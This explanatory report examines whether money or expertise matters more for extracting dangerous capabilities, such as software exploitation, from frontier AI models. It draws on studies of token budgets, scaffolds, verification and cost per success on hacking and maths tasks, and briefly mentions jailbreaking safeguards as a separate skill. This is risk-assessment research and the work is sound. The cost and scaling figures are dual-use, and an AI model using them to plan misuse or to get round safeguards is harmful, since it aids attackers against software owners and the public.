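# Money, expertise and access to dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models

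## What do money and expertise buy from a model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in much the same sense. Some of these models' abilities are dangerous capabilities, meaning that they could cause serious harm if somebody misused them. Examples include finding and exploiting flaws in software and helping to make a pathogen.

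It is unclear whether a non-specialist with $100,000 to spend on a model would get further than a specialist in the relevant field with $500 to spend on the same model. Some cases favour the non-specialist. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that about $100,000 of model use yielded a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, although the person running the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Other evidence favours the specialist, who can tell a sound result from one that is only plausible. The number of people able to misuse a model depends on what the model costs to run if money is enough, and on how many people have the training if skill in the field remains necessary.

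### Basic terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and developers charge by the token. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) prices the small model GPT-5.4 Mini at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. At those prices, a run of ten million tokens would cost between $7.50 and $45, depending on how many are read and how many are written. The most capable models cost more. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference spending is the money spent on it. Testers usually set a token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task.

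A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. An agent is a model that acts through tools with little supervision. Inside a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the result and try again. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the main techniques: careful prompts, tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds with one or several agents. According to research that AISI summarises, such techniques can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

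Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes uplift studies as controlled trials that compare people using a model with people using existing tools such as internet search. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift.

### Where the money goes

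The cost of tokens is the easiest to measure, and Anthropic's figure for HAWK includes only that cost. The evaluation group METR, in a review of ways to score AI agents, argues that expenditure should ideally include every cost, such as the cost of running experiments. For example, a model that proposes a faster algorithm has to test it on a computer, which adds to the expense.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment in AI systems and human experts, calculates costs from tokens for the models and salary for the humans, plus computing for both. It prices a high-end graphics processor at $2.50 an hour and a human researcher at $119 an hour. At those rates, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as nearly 48 hours on the processor, or about 26 million output tokens from GPT-5.4 Mini, so a budget goes much further where the model can work without people.

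The line between money and expertise also blurs because a rich non-specialist can hire a specialist. This may be simple in lawful work, but someone planning harm has to find a specialist who is willing and will keep quiet, which takes more than paying the market wage.

The remaining expense is equipment and materials, such as a laboratory or specialised hardware. More tokens do not supply these, and money cannot always buy them. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) divide the improvements that users can add to a finished model into three groups. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model is run. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and further training for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from restricted assets, including classified data and expertise that only governments hold. Much of this restricted material is not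 for sale, so it stays with the few actors who already have it.

### Where expertise comes in

Expertise is first needed to choose a problem that is worth attacking and might be solvable. Models seem to need more help with this choice than with the work that follows. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as it is in vulnerability discovery, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at modelling adversaries.

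Steering comes next, and includes dividing the problem into parts and noticing when the model has gone down a dead end. It draws on two sorts of skill. When AISI describes how malicious actors differ, it separates the technical ability to apply elicitation techniques from the subject knowledge needed to write effective prompts and assess the output. A person may have only one of these, like a biologist who is poor at handling models or a skilled model user who programs but knows no biology.

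Skill at using models appears to improve results by itself. In its March *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, and about 3 points more often within the same narrow tasks. The difference is modest, and practice may not be the cause. Early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

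Building the scaffold is a programming job. Goemans and colleagues note that complicated scaffolds take expertise and computing to build and test, but that the method spreads freely once it is known. Many users can therefore benefit from one builder's work without having the skill themselves.

Someone must then check the output and act on it. Checking a claimed weakness in a cipher may take a cryptographer, unless the user can test it by running the attack. Acting on a laboratory plan takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A user can be skilled in one of these roles and unskilled in another, so "expert" and "novice" are imprecise unless a study specifies which role they describe.

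### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little alone. Let *M* stand for money and *E* for expertise, both on a scale from 0 to 10. If they are perfect substitutes, the result is *M* + *E*, so a rich novice (*M* = 9, *E* = 1) and a poor expert (*M* = 1, *E* = 9) both reach 10. If they are perfect complements, the result is the smaller of *M* and *E*, so both people reach 1, and raising the novice's money to 10 adds nothing. Real tasks fall somewhere between these extremes, and one project can contain stages of both kinds.

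Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a harmless example from mathematics. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and got back a proof of a conjecture about 60 years old. Price knew nothing of the problem's history. Heise's *Creative solution* reports that the proof has passed verification in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

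Money can substitute for a good deal of mathematical skill when a mathematician has already stated an open problem in Lean. Someone in Price's position could pay for a thousand attempts at such a problem, discard the 999 failures unread, and keep the one that Lean accepts. As the research organisation Epoch AI puts it in describing a benchmark of such problems, "an accepted proof is a proof". The attempts need not be expensive. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model used roughly $2,000 in tokens to produce ten new mathematical results.

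If the same person instead pays for a thousand essays on why the Roman Republic fell, some may be excellent, but the buyer cannot tell which, and no program can determine it. Buying more essays only gives the buyer more to read. For this task, a larger budget is worth little without a historian's judgment.

If attempts are independent, and each costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, the expected cost of a success is *C*/*R*, a measure that METR's review takes from Erol and colleagues (2025). At $10 per attempt and a success rate of one in a hundred, a success costs $1,000 on average. If each attempt also costs *K* to check, the expected cost rises to (*C* + *K*)/*R*. With a specialist spending an hour checking each attempt, at the $119 hourly rate from *TasteVal*, a success costs $12,900. More than nine-tenths of that pays for the specialist, so cheaper tokens would barely change the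 total.

An experiment at AISI gives some idea of how much a reliable check helps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models any number of attempts, within a large budget, at questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told after each answer whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they received only an acknowledgement. Even the smaller figure overstates the gain for a user who cannot check answers, because the scoring gave credit if any answer in a run was right, and that user would not know which one to keep.

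Price used a single prompt, but the success also depended on other people's expertise. The problem came from a public catalogue that a mathematician maintains, so Price did not have to find a target. Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, recognised that the result was special and alerted experts. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to understand it. All this help was free. A person with a harmful aim could also use public lists and automatic checkers, but could hardly count on help from volunteers.

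### Which model, and with which safeguards

Differences in model access can be mistaken for differences in money or skill. The HAWK attack came from Claude Mythos, which Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) described in July 2026 as still unreleased, so another non-specialist with $100,000 could not simply have bought the same result that month. Under vetted access, a developer gives a stronger or less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and a professional security researcher is more likely to qualify than a hobbyist. If the professional then does better, the model may account for part of the difference.

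Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how long such an advantage lasts. In AISI's cyber tests, the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Goemans and colleagues add that spending more on inference can, within limits, bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one, so people denied access to the stronger model may be able to make up some of the difference with money.

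What a user gets from a model also depends on whether its safeguards are on. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, but a member of the public may get much less if the model refuses to help. Jailbreaking a model, which means getting past its safeguards with specially written prompts, is a separate skill that does not require knowledge of biology or cryptography. A novice may therefore fail at a task only because the model refused, and a comparison with experts that ignores this would overstate the value of expertise in the field.

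### Varying one input at a time

An experiment can isolate the effect of money by holding skill fixed and varying the budget. McFadyen and colleagues came close to this by having no human user. Their main tests ran every model in the same simple scaffold, with caps of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. Any gains from extra tokens in this set-up can be bought without a skilled operator. When performance is plotted against token budget, the researchers interpret the high end of the curve as informative about well-resourced actors and the low end as informative about misuse by people with few resources. If the curve levels off, a larger budget no longer helps in that set-up, and further progress has to come from a better scaffold, a better model or a person who knows the field. A test with a small budget can miss that plateau, since AISI found that recent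 models make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size in cyber tasks.

To isolate the effect of expertise, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 professionals of differing skill, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, the same coding agent and task. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. Without guidance, the agent invented the missing label from the same variables it then used for prediction, so the resulting accuracy of about 90 per cent or more was meaningless. Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 contained this error.

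Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid work. Novices tended to delegate, while experts more often broke the problem up and questioned the agent's output, and got less done in the time. If the work had been graded only on completeness, expertise would have seemed hardly to matter. The researchers acknowledge that a study of 20 people can only suggest hypotheses. They chose a task whose results are hard to verify because they expected human judgment to matter most there.

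An ordinary uplift study measures the effect of access to a model, rather than the effect of money or expertise. If novices with a model beat novices with a search engine, the model helps novices. The study would need to include specialists to show whether the model brings novices up to their level.

The most direct test of whether money can substitute for expertise would give both novices and experts small and large budgets. If the experts' lead shrinks as the budget grows, money is making up for missing skill, but if it widens, the two are complements. The task has to be hard enough that neither group reaches the top score, or the lead will shrink for that reason alone. McFadyen and colleagues had no human users, and Ma and colleagues gave everybody the same half-hour, so neither experiment can show how the experts' lead changes with budget. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting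 that AI narrows differences in skill when time is short and benefits experts more when time is unlimited. If time is a fair stand-in for money, that pattern is consistent with money and skill being complements.

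## How much more can a model do when more is spent on it?

When software can check the result, a larger token budget often lets a model solve tasks that it fails with a smaller one. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular each ran hacking exercises from their private collections with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and reads the result. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so both organisations used compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the model can continue.

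When the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

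The runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, they cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. At AISI's average price, $500 would pay for about 50 attempts at tasks of this size. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the researchers could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

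### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) treats a model's capability as a curve of score against the computing power the model may use. If the curve is still rising when a test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may therefore stay under a laboratory's risk threshold in a small test and cross it when somebody spends more on computing power.

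For 78 of its own hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grow as human time raised to an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These rise faster than the exponent implies, so they are only a rough guide.

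A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which here means the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the horizon's upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

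People also need longer for larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) therefore argues that a gain comes from heavier spending only if the model's cost rises as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. Otherwise the model is doing more work at the same rate. AISI's figures suggest some of both. The smaller budget was 2.5 million tokens for 2 hours of human work, or 1.25 million per hour. The larger was 50 million tokens for 14 hours, or about 3.6 million per hour. The budget grew twentyfold while the length of the tasks grew sevenfold, so the tokens used per hour of human work nearly tripled.

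This calculation is rough because a budget is a maximum, and many runs end before reaching it. Greenblatt also points out, in an exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord about METR's data, that figures for small budgets can come from cutting long runs short. A model that works to a small budget from the start might do better.

The objection is important for predicting whether AI will stay cheaper than human labour, but less so for assessing misuse. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, 14 hours of a researcher's time costs $1,666, whereas every run in AISI's March study cost less than $60. A novice may be unable to do the work however many hours they spend, so the total cost of using a model matters more to them than how that cost compares with a specialist's wage.

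*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another's computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power in use to match it. It also found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period examined, although that number has grown over time.

### One long run or several short ones

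A buyer can spend a budget serially, on one long run in which the model explores and corrects itself, or in parallel, on several separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tested both. Their study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of which reuse AISI's earlier hacking data. In the main experiment, they ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other five benchmarks.

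The researchers added computing power in three ways. They raised the token budget to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, used compaction, and let the model submit up to 999 answers in one run. The table gives the average gain from the larger budgets, relative to the top of the range testers normally use. It then compares one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total budget.

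| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | Success, one run | Success, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
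| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already use large budgets for them.

Telling the model whether each answer was right helped less on the other benchmarks than on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it. The remaining three benchmarks showed no significant difference in eventual success. On TerminalBench, however, the models reached 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission with feedback, but only by the fourteenth without it. A reliable check can therefore save money even when it doesn't change the final result.

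Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only when each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts did better than one once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, but on FrontierMath the total had to exceed 9 million. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

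At still larger budgets, long runs lose their advantage over independent attempts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where every submission receives a numerical score. They used the Elo rating system from chess to compare the agents' progress with independent attempts. If 11 independent attempts are equally likely to be the best, the odds that the best of ten beats the remaining one are ten to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in spending.

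The agents at first improved faster than this, because they learned from earlier work in the same run. Later they improved more slowly, so starting a new run became a better use of tokens than continuing. On a shape-packing problem with 100 million tokens available, three medium-length runs beat one long run by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short runs by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%.

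Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then has trouble switching. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents tasked with improving other AI models. On school-level mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

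### What do 20 attempts buy?

Suppose an attempt costs $10, about AISI's average, and succeeds 5% of the time. The expected cost per success is $10/0.05, or $200. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the 20 attempts that $200 buys is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A 90% chance takes 45 attempts, which cost $450.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* uses this measure to argue that a task with a low success rate may still be affordable. The measure applies best to attackers who can retry without consequence, attack many systems and make do with an occasional success. If the first failure alerts the target, an attacker cannot simply pay for 20 attempts.

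Cost per success also depends on when the buyer abandons a run. Almost no runs succeed when the budget per run is very small, so each success is expensive, but when the budget is very large, much of the money goes on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found the lowest cost somewhere in between.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the rising part of this curve on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. With a limit of $0.80 per challenge, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of them at $1.03 per success. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased this to 86.4%, at $1.45 per success. The additional successes cost over $4 each, far more than the earlier ones but still a trivial sum.

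### Recognising the success

The 64% figure applies only if the buyer can tell which attempt worked. A buyer who cannot tell, and picks one of the 20 results at random, pays 20 times as much for the same 5% chance of being right as with one attempt.

Even a test that rejects most wrong answers can leave many among those it accepts, especially when the model finds the problem hard. Suppose that a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct answer, which passes, and a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) of producing a wrong answer that also passes. Only about 51% of the accepted answers are then correct, however many attempts the buyer pays for. If the model succeeds just 0.5% of the time, the share falls to about 9%.

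*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this problem in programming tasks, where tests written by people sometimes passed faulty code. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining harder tasks, an answer that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. Once the researchers counted the harm from accepting faulty code, further attempts soon made the overall result worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's accuracy is linked to how often its wrong answers pass the tests.

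An alternative is to ask the model to check its own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding agents whether finished code was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. In the main part of the study, ten models worked through chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. The models completed 51% of chains on average without help. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they received notice that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work. The notice did not identify the mistake, so knowing that something was wrong helped by itself.

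Other ways of selecting an answer give mixed results. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, found that some correct answers appeared in 1% of attempts or fewer. Choosing the most common answer misses these, and the gains from this method levelled off after several hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues report that, in a small pilot, having a model choose among several answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. A novice may therefore be able to buy some of the judgment needed, but a buyer who cannot check answers also cannot tell how well the model is choosing.

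### Shared blind spots

The 64% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the model succeeds half of the time on one task in ten and always makes the same mistake on the other nine, which still averages to 5%. In twenty attempts it will almost certainly solve the first kind of task and never solve the second, so its chance of solving a randomly chosen task is about 10%.

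*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. If the successes of *k* attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example the correlation is about 0.47, so 20 attempts are equivalent to about two independent ones, which at 5% each succeed about 10% of the time. The average cost per success over many tasks is still $200, but someone with a single target has a 90% chance of facing a task that no number of attempts will solve.

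Real models are somewhere between the two cases. When Cuadron and Gupta gave each model eight attempts at every chain, at least one attempt succeeded on 71% of chains, compared with 51% for a single attempt. If every chain had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that figure would have been over 99%. Switching models did not always help, because on 16% of the chains all ten models failed their first attempt. If the models' failures had been unrelated, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one.

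Retrying helps some models more than others of similar average ability. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing security flaws. GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on only 44 tasks, so retrying gained it little, while Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66. Opus solved 198 tasks at least once, and adding two models from other developers raised the total to 226. Paying for several models is therefore one way to vary the attempts, and it requires no knowledge of the subject.

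### Where extra spending does little

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau in these studies. Doctors wrote the criteria for grading its medical conversations, and all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet success rose from 50.1% to 78.4% when the researchers split the budget into ten attempts and gave credit for the best. The models often produced a better answer in one of the attempts, but someone had to recognise it. In runs without feedback, they sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A doctor choosing among the ten answers might capture much of the improvement, but a patient probably would not.

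AISI expects the largest gains where a model can test its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics, and smaller gains where feedback is absent, late or unreliable. The plateau on HealthBench is consistent with this, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that it could also come from gaps in the models' knowledge, the limits of the automated grader or an unsuitable scaffold.

The effect of extra spending can differ within a single field. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on defensive work, asking them to answer questions about a simulated security breach by searching computer logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made over 10% more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with the smaller limit and about an eighth as many tool calls, so choosing searches well mattered more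 than doing many of them.

### Budget varied, skill did not

These experiments show that spending more on a model makes it succeed more often on tasks whose results can be checked. In tests on simulated computer networks, AISI reported gains of up to 59% from a tenfold increase in tokens, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". None of the experiments varied the skill of the person using the model, so they don't measure how much expertise matters.

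Before the runs began, however, specialists had chosen tasks they knew were solvable, set up the tools and written the program that checked whether an attempt had succeeded. A novice with only a general aim would have to supply these things, find them in public sources or rely on the model for them.

Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that expertise remains useful as work goes on. They compared agents with human contestants' records in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days. In one contest they reproduced for two agents, the agents improved quickly and then levelled off during runs of up to three days. The ten best contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook both agents. But the contestants worked on the problem themselves, so the comparison does not measure how much they would have achieved by directing an agent.

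## Is the software built around a model a form of spending or of skill?

Designing a scaffold takes skill, and specialists designed the ones for the experiments on token budgets, but using a finished scaffold may take only money. If designs are easy to copy, a few skilled people can equip many unskilled users, but if every new task needs a new design, the number of capable users stays close to the number of designers.

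### What the parts do

A model by itself only produces text. The software built around it, called a scaffold, reads that text, carries out any action it specifies, and adds the result to the model's next prompt. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five main parts of the software built around a model. Tools let the model read, search and edit files, or run programs. Memory management, which includes compaction, determines how much of the earlier record the model still sees. Planning often takes the form of a to-do list that the model updates. Subagents are additional copies of the model that each start with a fresh record, do part of the work and report to the main agent. Skills are written instructions for a procedure, such as diagnosing a failed build, which the model loads when it needs them.

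A scaffold can also run automatic checks and return any failure to the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that models start almost all repairs themselves, so the result often depends on whether the scaffold returns the failure in a form the model can use.

Hu and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides little more than a command line, and added parts to it to measure what each contributes. Two open-weight models had to write 200 programs from scratch, each matching the behaviour of an existing program. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

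| Addition to the minimal scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Subagents for software work in general | lower score | lower score |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents helped only when the researchers fitted them to the task, for example by having one study how the original program behaved. Subagents based on the usual stages of software development worsened the results. The gain therefore came from knowing what this task required, which is a form of expertise. Compaction more than halved the number of tokens the models read, but probably discarded details needed later. It is more useful in very long runs, such as AISI's hacking exercises.

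### An early estimate of the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares scaffolds and similar additions using a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times as much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs as well as the enhanced one. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

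Most of the additions they reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the computing to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some additions needed no further training but were expensive to run. One agent scaffold achieved a gain of more than 10 on a programming test by using about 80 times as much inference.

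Davidson and colleagues concluded that many different actors could enhance frontier models. Their figures cover computing but not the labour of developing each technique, so they do not measure the skill required. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate.

### Seven expert teams and their running costs

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, is better evidence of what specialised scaffolds cost. Teams competed to build systems that used language models alongside conventional security tools to find and patch flaws in open-source software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help.

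According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. The average was about $152 per successful task, where a task was demonstrating a flaw, patching it, assessing a bug report or linking related findings. Total spending was about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, a figure that is higher partly because seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

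These figures exclude the labour of building the systems. The teams came from universities and security companies, and the top three won a total of $8.5 million in prizes, nearly 24 times what all seven systems spent in the final.

More money would probably not have changed the competition's ranking. *SoK*, an analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and that five of the seven used less than a quarter of the language-model budget. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because its system kept working while the second- and third-place systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues judge that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

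They also tested how much of the patching needed a specialised scaffold. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave two agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet an input that triggered it, under laboratory conditions. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding scaffold, produced valid patches for 33 flaws, and a simple agent specialised for security produced them for 31. The finalists' systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents had patched, mainly because of the practical difficulties of running a large system unattended.

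The two agents together used $341 of model time, but experts then spent two person-weeks checking the patches. Those 80 hours would cost $9,520 at *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour. Neither scaffold could replace the experts, because 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong, as were 46% of those from the specialised agent.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds on the same model

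Commercial coding scaffolds contain far more engineering than the simplest research ones, but often perform no better. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own two general scaffolds on long software tasks, and resampled the results to allow for chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a METR scaffold that just loops between acting and reading the result in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

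Changing the scaffold may also affect results no more than rerunning the same one. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No scaffold was consistently best. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run, while changing the model altered 26%.

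Costs varied more. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for one, with no detectable gain. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking tasks, where the choice of scaffold affected quality modestly but running time and cost substantially.

Some studies do find large gaps between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software work and 34% in a generalist one. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can cause a gap this large. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A user who cannot diagnose such a fault may blame the model, or pay for more attempts that fail for the same reason.

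Newer models narrow the gap between scaffolds on some tasks. Hu and colleagues found that, on a public test of fixing bugs in existing software, the advantage of OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own bug-fixing experiments, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Scores on some of these tests are now too high to leave much room for a gap. In Liu and Han's larger set of bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% in every scaffold.

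Stronger models may gain more from their scaffolds on open-ended work. When Hu and colleagues had models write whole programs, only the newest ones consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on questions that require browsing and reading files. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, although Starace had predicted that capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the others, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so scaffolds with a separate planning step may have done work the models normally do themselves.

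AISI's study of larger token budgets could not separate the two contributions either. But its comparison of models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

### One person and a team of agents

In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines and used about six billion output tokens. At the $40 per million tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost $240,000, though the agents ran on an internal model that Anthropic does not sell. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the only mathematical guidance, which was occasional instructions about which parts to do first.

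The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built for this kind of work. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel. The human contribution was therefore larger than Peng's few instructions suggest, since the platform already contained much of what its designers knew about organising a large proof.

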